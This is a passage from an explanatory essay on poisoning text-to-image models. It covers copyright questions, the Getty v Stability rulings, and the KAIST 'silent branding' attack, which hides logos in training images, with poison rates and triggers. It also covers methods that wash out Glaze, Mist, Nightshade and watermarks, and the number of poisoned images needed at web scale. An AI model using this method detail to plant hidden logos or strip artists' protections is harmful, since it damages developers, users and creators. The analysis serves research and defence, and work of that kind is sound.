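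Poison also undermines a mathematical version of the no-access defence, called near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023. It compares the released model with a "safe" model trained without access to the work $c$. For a given prompt, it guarantees that

$$\Pr[\text{model copies } c] \;\le\; 2^{k} \cdot \Pr[\text{safe model copies } c]$$

where a smaller $k$ means the two models are more alike. The guarantee is useful only if the safe model almost never copies the work. Suppose the developer builds the safe model by removing every picture that looks like $c$. The poison stays in, and the safe model might copy the target 33% of the time when it receives the trigger prompt. With $k = 1$, the released model could then copy it 66% of the time and still meet the standard.

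Cohen shows that a model can meet this standard and still reproduce its training data word for word, even without poison. He proposes that a dataset gives access to a work if any item in it "stems from" that work, whatever the item looks like. Both kinds of poison would probably count, since an attacker makes them from the protected picture, and SilentBadDiffusion's pictures contain pieces cut from it. But to apply this definition, a developer would need to know the origin of every picture, and a developer can't tell that from a scraped file.

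Cohen also proves that differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single item, can protect users against accidental copying. The proof requires that at most one item in the dataset derives from any one copyrighted work, and poison violates this condition. In differential privacy, one item can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $m$ items by up to $e^{m\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 5$, a value from one of Cohen's examples, this factor is about 150 for one picture and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for ten related pictures, which is too large to guarantee anything.

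Lu and colleagues suggest a different way of broadening what counts as access. They would treat any training picture whose encoding is close to that of a protected work as an "acknowledgment" of the work. This would catch a company that disguises works to hide its use of them. It would also help a dishonest owner, who could plant a disguised version of the work and then cite it as proof of access. SilentBadDiffusion creates the same difficulty under Cohen's definition, because the dataset contains material from the work that the owner put there. A fair rule would also have to consider who planted the material and whether the developer knew about it.

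### What the courts have decided so far

The Getty case in Britain shows that a matching output may not be enough to win. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that it took place in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, but the High Court rejected this in November 2025. According to the law firm CMS, the court accepted that a model could in principle be an "article" under the relevant law, but found that Stable Diffusion didn't embody any copies of Getty's works.

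If that reasoning stands, an owner who forged evidence would struggle to use that evidence to get a model itself declared an infringing copy, but might still sue over the images the model generates. The judge allowed Getty to appeal, and wrote in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that no court had considered before what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in 2026.

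Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over generated pictures that showed its watermarks. According to a summary on Mondaq, the judge held Stability responsible rather than the person who typed the prompt, because the company controlled the training data. A court that applied the same reasoning to copyright might hold a developer responsible for a copy even if the claimant had prompted it. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the European Union's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright, though such opinions don't bind the court. Getty's case concerned ordinary training data, so it leaves open whether a developer could escape liability by proving that the claimant had planted the pictures.

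## Poison that puts a logo into images without any trigger words

Stable Diffusion accidentally reproduced Getty's watermarks because many of its training pictures contained them. Jang, Choi and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, produced the same effect deliberately in *Silent Branding Attack*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025. They blended a logo into ordinary training pictures and left the captions unchanged. Models trained on these pictures drew the logo in response to prompts that mentioned neither a logo nor a brand.

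### Why a model draws something the captions leave out

In their first experiment, according to their project page, the researchers fine-tuned models such as SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that didn't describe it. When they then asked for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy kept appearing.

People who fine-tune models already use this effect. In *IntentTuner*, a paper on a tool for preparing fine-tuning data, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2024) explain that a trainer who wants the phrase "superhero landing" to stand for a pose should delete every other description of the pose from the captions, so that the model links the pose to that phrase. A trainer who wants to be able to change a feature later, such as hair colour, should describe it in the captions, because otherwise the model may link it to some other word. The toy's captions had no single phrase the model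 could link it to, so the toy became part of whatever the model generated.

A little probability makes this clearer. A model that reproduced the statistics of its training data exactly would draw the logo for a caption of type $y$ with probability

$$\Pr[\text{logo} \mid y] = \frac{p_y}{p_y + c_y}$$

where $p_y$ is the number of training pictures with that type of caption that contain the logo, and $c_y$ is the number that don't. If captions always name the logo when it is present, $p_y$ is zero for all other captions, and ordinary prompts give unbranded images. But if captions never name it, and the attacker adds it to a random quarter of the pictures, the probability is 25% for every type of caption. A user can't avoid the logo by choosing different words.

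### How the attack hides a logo

A logo in every picture is harder to spot than an unexplained toy would be, because logos are small and people are used to seeing them on things. The KAIST team's program adds a logo to each picture in three stages, using existing image models.

The program first fine-tunes SDXL on a few pictures of the logo so that it can draw the logo. SDXL then makes slight edits to the training picture, several times over, to find where a logo would look natural. Because SDXL was trained on many pictures of branded objects, it tends to put the logo in a believable place without further guidance. Finally, the program repaints only that spot in the original picture, matching the picture's style, and sharpens the logo's details. The method works poorly on smooth scenes such as snowfields, where the logo either stands out or fails to appear.

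These changes averaged 0.095 on the LPIPS scale for one dataset and 0.102 for the other, above the budget of 0.07 that Shan and colleagues set for Nightshade. Anyone who looks at the right spot can see the logo, so the attack depends on it looking as if it belongs in the picture.

To test whether inspectors would notice the poisoning, the team showed people 25 pictures poisoned with the same logo and 25 originals. The participants judged whether each picture was suitable for training and marked any that seemed manipulated. They rejected only about 0.5% to 1.5% of the pictures, whether poisoned or not. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rejected about 6% of the poisoned pictures, close to its rate for the originals. Both people and GPT-4o easily caught logos that the team pasted in at random. GPT-4o could also find the blended logo when it examined several pictures together.

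An alignment filter is even less likely to help, because adding the logo changed the CLIP score between picture and caption by only 0.008 on average. LAION's cut-off for English pairs was 0.28, so the filter could remove only pictures that had barely passed without the logo.

### How often the logo appears

In the main tests, the team fine-tuned SDXL on two datasets. One was a subset of a public collection of Midjourney images, which stood in for a large, high-quality dataset. The other contained cards from a 1920 tarot deck, which people use to teach a model the deck's style. The team invented eight logos and used six real ones that SDXL couldn't already draw. For each poisoned model, they generated 100 images from new prompts and used a detector to check them for the logo.

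The table gives the share of images that contained the logo, averaged over the invented logos in the tests without a trigger. The last two columns come from a variant with trigger words, which the team tested on the Midjourney images.

| Share of training pictures poisoned | No trigger, Midjourney | No trigger, Tarot | Trigger "4K, high quality" | Trigger "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
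| 5% | – | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | – | – |

Without a trigger, the logo appeared roughly half as often in the output as in the training data. The simple formula predicts equal rates, so the model learned the logo imperfectly. SDXL had already been trained on a huge number of pictures without the logo, and a small logo probably contributes little to the training loss. The detector may also have missed some stylised logos. People and GPT-4o confirmed that the images it flagged did contain the logo, but checking flagged images can't show how many logos the detector missed.

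Poisoning 5% of the pictures with a trigger worked about as well as poisoning 100% without one. The attacker creates the trigger either by adding "4K, high quality" only to the poisoned pictures' captions or by putting the logo only on backpacks. Both triggers exploit concept sparsity, since few clean pictures share the trigger and $c_y$ is therefore small. An attacker who wants the logo to appear for every prompt loses this advantage, because every clean picture in the dataset then weakens the poison.

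*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) reports a similar result with a real brand. The researchers collected 125 pictures of Pepsi and changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions. They duplicated the pictures to make 500 samples, mixed these with 100,000 ordinary image-caption pairs, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1. A clearly recognisable Pepsi logo appeared in 3.4% of generated images after four passes through the data and in 54.8% after ten. Poison made up only 0.5% of the data, but the model had probably seen Pepsi's logo before, which would have made it easier to learn than an invented one. Removing duplicates would also have left at most 125 of the poisoned samples.

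The KAIST attack also relied on the model seeing the training data repeatedly. With every Midjourney picture poisoned, the first logo appeared after an average of about ten passes through the data. With a quarter of the images poisoned, it took 28 passes for the Midjourney pictures and 82 for the tarot cards. As with SilentBadDiffusion, the need for repeated passes makes the attack more realistic for fine-tuning than for training a base model.

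The attack barely affected the usual quality scores. For the Midjourney data, the CLIP score between prompts and images was 0.313 after training on poisoned pictures and 0.314 after training on the originals. For the tarot data, the similarity to the deck's style was 0.872 with poisoned pictures and 0.880 with the originals. A developer would see no problem in these scores, but might well notice the same unfamiliar symbol recurring after looking through a few dozen images.

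The attack also worked on other models, since the team doesn't compute the poison against a particular encoder. When every training picture was poisoned, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the logo in 27.6% of images after training on the Midjourney data and 44.9% after training on the tarot data. FLUX, a newer model from Black Forest Labs, drew it in 23.9% and 33.9%. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these numbers because the models' designs and image sizes differ, so FLUX's lower rates aren't good evidence that newer models resist the attack. FLUX's logos were also clearer and blended into the images more naturally.

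### Passing the logo to a second model

People who use a poisoned model may post its images online, where another developer could collect them for training. To test whether the logo would carry over to the new model, the team fine-tuned a clean model on images from a poisoned one. They did this four times.

| Trial | Images with the logo, first model | Images with the logo, second model |
|---|---|---|
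| 1 | 51% | 43% |
| 2 | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 18% | 7% |

In the first three trials, the second model's logo rate was more than 80% of the first's. This is surprising because, if the first model's images in trial 1 went into the training set unselected, only about half of them had the logo, and 50% poison in the main Midjourney test led to a rate of only 26%. A generated logo may be easier to learn than one blended into an existing picture, since it is already in a form that an image model can produce.

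Still, the rate fell every time, and it fell fastest where it started lowest. If each generation kept 84% of the previous rate, as in trial 1, a logo that began at 51% would fall to about 25% after four more generations. In practice it would probably fade faster, because a developer would mix the images with others. If one training picture in ten came from a model with a 51% rate, only about 5% of the data would contain the logo. The experiment shows that a logo can persist after the poisoned dataset is no longer used, but it gives no reason to expect a logo to spread through image models by itself.

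### Getty's watermark as a comparison at web scale

The KAIST tests all involved fine-tuning. The best evidence about a base model comes from the accidental case, which the High Court of Justice examined in detail in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Both sides' technical experts agreed that the likelihood of a watermark depends on at least the prompt and how often the mark appears in the training data. The model probably had to be trained on many different pictures that carried the mark and had different captions, since it would memorise the whole picture if trained on many copies of one.

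Ordinary users got watermarks they hadn't asked for. One had asked for a "photo of two girls hugging". Another, who wanted a Japanese temple garden, reported that about half of the images had something like Getty's grey stamp. But when Stability ran 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts through four versions of the model, with 4,000 image requests to each, none of the images had a watermark. If those images were independent samples, an average watermark rate above about 0.08% would be unlikely for any version. The true uncertainty is larger because each prompt produced several images. Both experts also thought the sample leaned towards artists' prompts and so probably underestimated the problem.

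Getty's mark was therefore rare overall but common for certain prompts. Phrases such as "news photo" and "vector art" made it more likely to appear, presumably because captions with similar wording often came with watermarked pictures. In the formula, $p_y$ was high for those captions and close to zero for most others. The accidental case resembles the KAIST team's trigger variant more than the version that works for any prompt.

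An attacker would find that version very hard to carry out against a base model. Aubin and colleagues kept 46.3 million pictures from LAION's English part. To make up a quarter of such a set, an attacker would have to get about 15 million branded pictures through the filters. Buying expired domains is cheaper, and it suits this attack because the old captions can stay unchanged. But Carlini and colleagues estimated that $1,000 a year would give control of only about 0.1% of COYO-700M. If the logo again appeared half as often in the output as in the data, the model would draw it in about one image in 2,000. This extrapolates far beyond the range the KAIST team tested, and the true rate could easily be zero.

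### Who could be a victim

The more realistic victim is someone who downloads another person's dataset. Users of sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai share collections for fine-tuning, and an attacker could copy a popular one, add a logo to any share of the images, even all of them, and upload the result. A small studio that trains a model on this copy might publish images with the logo without realising it.

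An attacker can also distribute a finished model instead of a dataset. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) describes how to spread such models through public rankings. In one example, the researchers generated pictures with a visible Nike logo and deleted the mention of the logo from the captions, leaving the word "boy". The model trained on these pictures links the logo to that word. People who download the model cannot inspect the training pictures.

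The KAIST team suggests that creators could also use the method to protect their copyright, by hiding a mark in their own pictures. If someone then fine-tuned a model on 20 of an artist's pictures to imitate that artist, every training picture would contain the mark. If the mark appeared in the model's output, it could help show where the training pictures came from, though it wouldn't spoil the imitation as Glaze is meant to. The imitator could remove the mark before training. Practitioners whom Zeng and colleagues interviewed already tried to remove watermarks, and one wanted to delete the seals and inscriptions from paintings.

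### Removing the logo

Purification, or processing an image to remove a perturbation while keeping the picture, shouldn't work against this attack. Blurring or regenerating fine detail might destroy Nightshade's perturbation, but here the logo is part of the picture. A purifier that preserves the picture will also preserve the logo, and one strong enough to erase the logo would probably ruin other small details too.

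In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) hide a nearly invisible logo in a picture. A separate image-editing model may later draw the logo clearly on a related object. They consider their method stealthier than the KAIST attack, whose logos a user can see in the generated image. Regenerating the picture's background usually removes the hidden logo.

To clean a dataset of visible logos, a developer has to find them and repaint those areas. This is much easier if the developer knows what to look for, as Stability did. It filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data from version 1.2 onwards, but version 1.2 still produced some watermarks. Later filtering seems to have worked better. Getty's side tried 2,600 times to get watermarks from SDXL and version 1.6 with prompts designed for the purpose and reported none, although other experiments produced a few.

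The High Court judgment also quotes an internal Stability chat from March 2023 about a Getty watermark drawn by a development version of SDXL. A staff member thought the watermark came from Getty pictures that people had copied to Pinterest, which would get around a filter that blocked only Getty's own site. The chat included a proposal to go back to an earlier checkpoint and resume training on data without watermarks, the same remedy that Ding and colleagues later recommended for implosion.

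A logo that nobody has seen before is harder to filter, because the developer must first notice that it keeps recurring. In tests on other kinds of attack, *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removed 98.4% of poison on average by looking for patterns across a whole dataset. However, it relies partly on repeated text, which a logo that captions don't mention doesn't provide.

Removing logos from a finished model isn't yet reliable either. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) reports that no existing method dependably erases an object's branding while still letting the model draw the object. The problem has grown because newer models such as SDXL and FLUX can precisely draw logos that the original Stable Diffusion often garbled. Some models also put familiar brands on objects without any attack, so a developer can't assume that someone planted an unrequested logo. *What's Pulling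 the Strings?* found this with Apple's logo on laptops.

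## The case that protective perturbations can be washed out

Glaze and Nightshade add a faint pattern that viewers should barely notice, so a trainer might be able to remove it and keep the picture. Sceptics think this makes any protective perturbation unreliable in principle.

### The artist has to act first

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. An artist has to choose a perturbation before posting a picture, and can't change it once someone has downloaded a copy. Someone who later trains on that copy can try every cleaning tool available by then and keep the best result. The protection therefore fails if any one of these tools works, including tools invented after the picture was posted.

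Replacing a picture with a better-protected version doesn't solve the problem, because the old copy may survive in a web archive or a scraper's files. Artists also have no way to check how well a tool protects their own style. Hönig and colleagues therefore say the tools give a false sense of security.

The asymmetry is probably weaker for Nightshade than for Glaze. An imitator whose first attempt fails can clean the same 20 pictures another way and try again the same day. A company that finds a fault in its base model has to clean far more data and repeat a much more expensive training run, even if it can start from an earlier checkpoint.

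### Why cleaning doesn't require finding the poison

A 512 by 512 pixel picture contains 786,432 colour values. A perturbation changes most of them very slightly, and it works because the changes are coordinated. If each of $n$ changes moves the picture's encoding a distance $a$ towards the destination concept, together they move it $na$. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move it only about $a\sqrt{n}$. If all 786,432 values change, the coordinated changes move the encoding nearly 900 times as far as random ones.

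A barely visible perturbation can make a dog look like a cat to the encoder because its many small changes are coordinated to push towards "cat". This coordination also makes the effect fragile. In a simplified model of the encoder, if cleaning replaces 90% of the coordinated changes with unrelated ones, the push falls to about a tenth. The picture of the dog doesn't depend on such precise coordination, because the dog's outline, colours and pose cover large areas and are much stronger than the perturbation.

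Cleaning can disrupt the perturbation in several ways. Rescaling or blurring averages neighbouring pixels. Adding random noise masks the perturbation, and a diffusion model can then remove both. An image-to-image model can disrupt it further by redrawing the picture based on what it has learned about ordinary pictures. In a photo of a dog, for example, it tends to fill in ordinary fur instead of copying the perturbation.

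A company can apply any of these methods to every picture it collects without knowing which ones are poisoned. It could also train on a fully cleaned Nightshade sample, which would be an ordinary photograph of a dog with a correct caption. Dirty-label poison would survive cleaning, since changing the pixels doesn't correct a false caption.

### The user study of Glaze and similar tools

Hönig and colleagues tested the protection tools Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, the last of which was designed to prevent fake pictures of real people. They used 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists. They protected the pictures, cleaned them, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and generated images from ten prompts per artist.

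Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each image made from protected art with one from a model fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected pictures. Five people judged each pair, some for quality and others for style. The success rate was the share of judgements that favoured the image made from protected art. A rate of 50% would mean the protection had no remaining effect, and a rate near 0% would mean it almost always spoiled the imitation.

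The best single method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the picture, then uses a diffusion model to enlarge and restore it. Its median success rate was above 40% for all three tools. Glaze's developers had tested a similar method and reported that Glaze withstood it, so a small variation reversed the result. When Hönig and colleagues took the best of four methods for each image, the imitations beat those made from unprotected art. That comparison favours the cleaned pictures, though, because the unprotected ones had only one attempt.

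Glaze often failed even when nobody cleaned the pictures. About 30% of the images made from Glaze-protected art were rated better than those made from unprotected art, while the tool's original evaluation implied a maximum of 10%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to their fine-tuning script, a standard one that differed slightly from the Glaze team's, and artists can't control which script an imitator uses.

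The study covered only ten artists, and the results varied widely among them. Cleaning worked worst for artists whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. The judges weren't artists, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. Professional illustrators might notice differences that these judges missed, although an artist's customers might miss them too. The study didn't test Nightshade or measure the poisoning of a base model.

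### Ordinary image models as cleaning tools

By 2026, cleaning no longer required a specialised tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image models with a short instruction to remove noise. They used models including FLUX and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o, without adapting them to any particular protection. The table shows the main result for each of the six schemes they attacked, using the model they judged best for that scheme.

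| Scheme | Purpose | Measure | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Prevent face manipulation | Reconstructed faces that match the original | 0% | 78% |
| Mist | Prevent style imitation | Generated images with the right style among CLIP's top three guesses | 1% | 75% |
| SIREN | Trace pictures used in fine-tuning | Detection rate | 100% | 2% |
| PRC | Watermark | Detection rate | 100% | 26% |
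| Tree-Ring | Watermark | Detection rate | 100% | 68% |
| VINE | Watermark | Detection rate | 100% | 88% |

Mist is the only tool here that protects an artist's style. The test used only 19 of Van Gogh's pictures, and CLIP ranked his style first for just 4% of the images after cleaning. The comparison also has no figure for unprotected pictures, so it shows a large improvement but does not show a full recovery.

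A second test of Mist used photographs of cats. In more than 80% of pairs, participants found images based on GPT-4o's cleaned pictures more convincing as cats than images based on unprotected photographs. But Mist had done little to disguise the cats. Without cleaning, participants judged the image from unprotected photographs a better fit for "cat" in only 38% of pairs, although it was always the less noisy one. The test is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o can draw attractive cats than that it can remove a disguise.

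VINE resisted regeneration better because it puts its watermark in broad, smooth variations instead of fine detail. Pleimling and colleagues found that much of the watermark lay near the edges of the image, and that cropping away 0.7% of the image reduced detection to 7%. They still consider broad variations a promising place to hide a signal. But a perturbation that is harder to wash out may also be easier to see. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this trade-off in Mist, whose design makes it more robust to some kinds of processing but leaves more visible marks than Glaze does.

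The researchers also tried to make UnGANable's protection survive cleaning by including a cleaning model in the process that computes its perturbation. Of 17 faces whose original protection had failed, only three withstood cleaning with the new version. A similar attempt with SIREN failed completely. These failures support the sceptics' argument, since the defender knew exactly which cleaning model the attacker would use.

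Newer and larger models generally cleaned better, so pictures that artists protected in 2024 now face much stronger tools than existed then. However, Pleimling and colleagues didn't attack Glaze or Nightshade, or train a base model on poisoned pictures that had been cleaned. Some Nightshade pictures appeared in their survey, but only as attention checks.

### Repairing a picture's encoding

*Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) targets the damage that a perturbation does to a picture's encoding. Encoding and then decoding an ordinary picture gives nearly the same picture back, but a protected picture comes back noticeably different. For photographs of faces, the protection method AdvDM raised the average difference from 0.03 to 0.12 on the LPIPS scale. Protected pictures were also harder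 to learn from, and Anti-DreamBooth raised the fine-tuning loss by about 25%.

The method repairs the encoding in two stages. The first adjusts the encoding until it decodes to an image close to the published picture and a diffusion model can process it easily. The second restores lost detail by keeping every pixel close to its published value.

To test the method, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on five photographs of each of 50 people. The table gives the FID between the generated images and the original photographs, where lower is better. Without protection or cleaning, the FID was 172.

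| Protection | Not cleaned | Noise added | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 364 | 187 | 168 |
| SimAC | 307 | 182 | 170 |
| AdvDM | 237 | 207 | 181 |
| PhotoGuard | 210 | 178 | 172 |
| DisDiff | 175 | 177 | 166 |

The two-stage method removed nearly all of the measured damage. Adding noise alone removed most of the damage from Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC and PhotoGuard, and nearly half of the damage from AdvDM. DisDiff had done almost no damage. Recovery was less complete with textual inversion, the lighter form of fine-tuning, where AdvDM raised the FID for faces from 188 to 257 and cleaning lowered it only to 225.

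Xu and colleagues also cleaned unprotected photographs, and the FID improved slightly, from 172 to 169. This suggests that a trainer can clean a whole collection without harming the unprotected pictures, at least when the goal is to learn faces. They didn't test Glaze or Nightshade, or measure whether cleaning keeps a base model from being poisoned.

### When protection makes editing easier

Some protected pictures may even be slightly easier to exploit. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures, then measured how well each result matched the prompt. They tested PhotoGuard on photographs, and Mist and Glaze on paintings.

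When the prompt was for a photograph in a new art style, edits of the PhotoGuard-protected version matched the prompt at least as well as edits of the original in 68% or 78% of cases, depending on the measure. The proposed explanation is that the model treats the perturbation as noise and replaces the noisy areas with new content from the prompt.

The effect was much weaker for the artists' tools Mist and Glaze, where the share was only 54–57%, and about 50% would mean no effect. The scores also compare the edited image with the prompt, not with the original, so part of the gain could come from the model discarding more of the artist's picture, which the artist might prefer. The experiments involved no training and didn't include Nightshade, so they provide evidence that Glaze doesn't prevent this kind of editing, but little evidence about poisoning.

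### Whether the results apply to Nightshade

Nightshade's perturbation works much as Glaze's does, by changing the features an image encoder extracts, so methods that remove one would probably weaken the other. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) offers some direct support for this, as it reports that a tool called LightShed can automatically detect and remove both.

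Weights & Biases' *Nightshade A New Tool to Protect Artists Against AI Bad Actors* reports that Nightshade's designers made its alterations robust to cropping, compression and added noise. Those edits are much milder than having a modern model redraw the picture.

The missing experiment is to clean a set of Nightshade samples, add them to the data for a base model's continued training, and count how many wrong images the model then generates. Removing only part of the perturbation might raise the number of samples needed from 100 to 1,000, or it might make the attack useless at any realistic number. The fine-tuning studies can't show which would happen.

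### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze team about their findings before publishing them. In a University of Chicago note, the team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and announced version 2.1 to resist it. The team's main technical objection is that removing more of Glaze also removes more of the artist's own detail, because the added noise makes the diffusion model fill in many of the picture's pixels. The team says this matters most for faces, textured paintings and high-contrast work, while flat, smooth styles lose less and are easier to clean.

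The objection is probably right for some pictures, but the user study shows that the loss is often small. If cleaning had destroyed most of what makes a style recognisable, the judges would have preferred the imitations made from unprotected art far more often. The team also based its first assessment on its own version of the cleaning method, and later added that the researchers' code produced better-quality images.

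The detail lost in cleaning matters even less for Nightshade. Someone imitating a painter needs the brushwork, but a base model can learn what a dog looks like from a picture with slightly wrong fur. A developer might still hesitate to run a whole dataset through a cleaning model, since the new model could learn the cleaning model's artifacts. MOSS-Image's developers, for example, removed AI-generated pictures from their training data.

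Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had raised a different objection to an earlier cleaning method, IMPRESS. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, they argued that it had little effect for artists whose work the base model hadn't already learned well. Noisy upscaling doesn't seem to have this limitation, since its success rate was 42% for the historical artists and 44% for the contemporary ones.

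In the user study, adding noise alone significantly weakened the protection of Glaze version 1.1.1. The University of Chicago's Glaze website states that screenshots, resizing, compression, smoothing and added noise don't break Glaze, because its changes differ from picture to picture and are hard to locate. But a cleaning method can disrupt a perturbation without locating it.

Version 2.1, which may well be stronger, is the latest Glaze update aimed at an attack. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* page describes version 2.2 only as adding support for newer Nvidia graphics cards. Neither of the 2026 studies included Glaze, so they don't show how version 2.1 performs against the newer cleaning methods.

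### Is imperfect protection still worth having?

The Glaze team compares its tools to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The team says artists understand that the contest with attackers is ongoing and will treat their pictures again when a better version appears.

The comparison with spam filtering leaves out an important difference in timing. A spam filter examines a message after the spammer has written it, and the filter's owner can update it before the next message arrives. An artist is in the spammer's position, because the picture has already been published when the trainer chooses a filter.

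A tool that works for only a year may still prevent some imitation during that year, and many imitators won't bother to clean the images. Whether the tool leaves an artist better off depends on what the artist would have done without it. Someone who has to post a portfolio to find work loses only processing time and some image quality if the protection fails. Hönig and colleagues warn that someone who posts only because of Glaze could end up worse off.

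Nightshade can work as a deterrent without defeating every trainer if it makes scraping expensive enough. The cost of cleaning depends heavily on the method and on how many pictures the trainer needs. Xu and colleagues' method takes six minutes per picture. The table compares its cost with that of a hypothetical method that takes five seconds, both at $4 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion.

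| Pictures to clean | Six minutes each | Five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (one artist's style) | $7 | 10 cents |
| 100,000 (the continued-training tests) | $40,000 | $560 |
| 46.3 million (the English LAION pictures kept for MONET) | $18.5 million | $260,000 |
| 600 million (LAION-Aesthetic) | $240 million | $3.3 million |

The expense of cleaning pictures clearly doesn't protect an artist from an individual imitator. It could stop a small developer from cleaning hundreds of millions of pictures, and the slow method would be impractical even for many large developers. But a developer can discard unsuitable pictures before cleaning, and simple blurring or added noise takes very little computation. A developer who can identify suspicious pictures would have even fewer to clean.

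## How many poisoned images a web-scale model would take

A developer may not need to clean any pictures if the dataset is large enough to make the poison ineffective. The figure of about 100 images comes from updates of 100,000 pairs, but developers train base models on hundreds of millions of pictures. Whether 100 would still be enough depends on what determines the poison's effect: the number of poison images, their share of the whole dataset, or their number relative to clean images of the same concept.

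In an update of 100,000 image-caption pairs, a word that appears in 0.1% of captions has 100 clean images, so 100 poison images would match them one for one. Including images captioned with related words might raise the clean total to 200. The table compares this update with larger training runs, assuming that about 0.2% of the data relates to the concept.

| Training run | Related clean images | Poison images | Poison as a share of the dataset | Poison relative to related clean images |
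|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update on 100,000 pairs | 200 | 100 | 0.1% | 50% |
| From scratch on 1 million pairs | 2,260 | 45 | 0.005% | 2% |
| 600 million pairs, same 2% | 1.2 million | 24,000 | 0.004% | 2% |
| 600 million pairs, 100 poison images | 1.2 million | 100 | 0.00002% | 0.008% |

In the last case, the model would see an average of 12,000 clean related pictures between one poison image and the next.

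### The 2% rule

The second and third rows use a rule that Shan and colleagues measured on the model they trained from scratch. The amount of poison needed grew linearly with the clean data, and averaged about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. For a dataset of $N$ images, of which a fraction $f$ relates to the concept, the number of poison images is

$$P \approx 0.02\, f N$$

In LAION-Aesthetic, $N$ is about 600 million. If $f$ is 0.2%, 1.2 million clean images are related to the concept, and the attacker needs about 24,000 poison images. Over 92% of concepts have a smaller $f$, so most would need fewer. The next table applies the rule to other concepts and to two other datasets, assuming each concept is equally common in all three.

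| Concept (share of related images) | 46.3 million images (MONET's English LAION part) | 600 million (LAION-Aesthetic) | 3 billion (MOSS-Image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fantasy" (0.047%) | 440 | 5,600 | 28,000 |
| A concept at 0.2% | 1,900 | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| "Sculpture" (0.98%) | 9,100 | 118,000 | 590,000 |
| "Portrait" (3.28%) | 30,000 | 394,000 | 2 million |

An estimate of 24,000 poisoned images is 240 times the usual figure of 100. It is closer to the thousands of samples that Zhao said attackers would need, and well below the millions that the Brown Political Review gave. The estimate counts only images that reach the training set. If a pipeline kept one image in 45, as MONET's did with LAION, and kept poisoned images at the same rate, people would have to post about 1.1 million.

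Carlini and colleagues estimated that spending $60 a year on expired domains would give an attacker control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. The captions of those images cover many subjects. If 0.2% of them related to the target, the attacker would have about 80 useful images, while the rule requires 16,000 for a dataset of that size. Choosing domains by caption would help, but the attacker would need to find 200 times as many relevant images.

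### How far the rule can stretch

The biggest assumption is that a rule measured with a few thousand related clean images still holds with 1.2 million, more than 500 times as many. The number of poisoned images needed could grow more slowly. If clean images changed the model's weights in completely unrelated directions, their combined effect would grow only with the square root of their number, and the estimate would fall from 24,000 poisoned images to about 1,000. The team measured linear growth, which is evidence against this.

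The rule also fits the team's own continued-training results poorly. The existing models had learned an average concept from 986,000 clean images, so under the rule an attack would need about 20,000 poison samples, yet 100 were enough for SDXL. Counting only the roughly 200 related images in the update doesn't fit the results either, because four poison images would then be enough.

A likely explanation is that clean pictures from earlier training no longer compete, since the model isn't training on them any more, but the attacker still needs some minimum number of samples to overwrite what the model has learned. If that minimum is about 100, the requirement would be roughly

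$$P \approx \max(100,\; 0.02\, f N)$$

with $N$ counting only the images in the current training run. The literal figure of 100 would then hold for any concept with up to 5,000 related clean images in the run. For a concept at 0.2%, that means an update of up to 2.5 million images. This formula is only a guess that reconciles the two results, and nobody has tested it on a run of hundreds of millions.

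### Whether the damage lasts

Training a poisoned model on more clean images probably repairs only a small part of the damage. Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept with 500 samples, then trained the model on 200,000 more clean images. The model still failed to draw the concept 84% of the time. The initial failure rate was probably about 97%, the figure for SDXL after 300 samples.

But for most concepts, 200,000 clean images would include at most about 400 related ones, fewer than the 500 poison samples. The test shows that a modest update won't fix a poisoned word by accident, but not that poison from the first tenth of a very long training run would survive the rest, when the model might see a million correct pictures of the concept.

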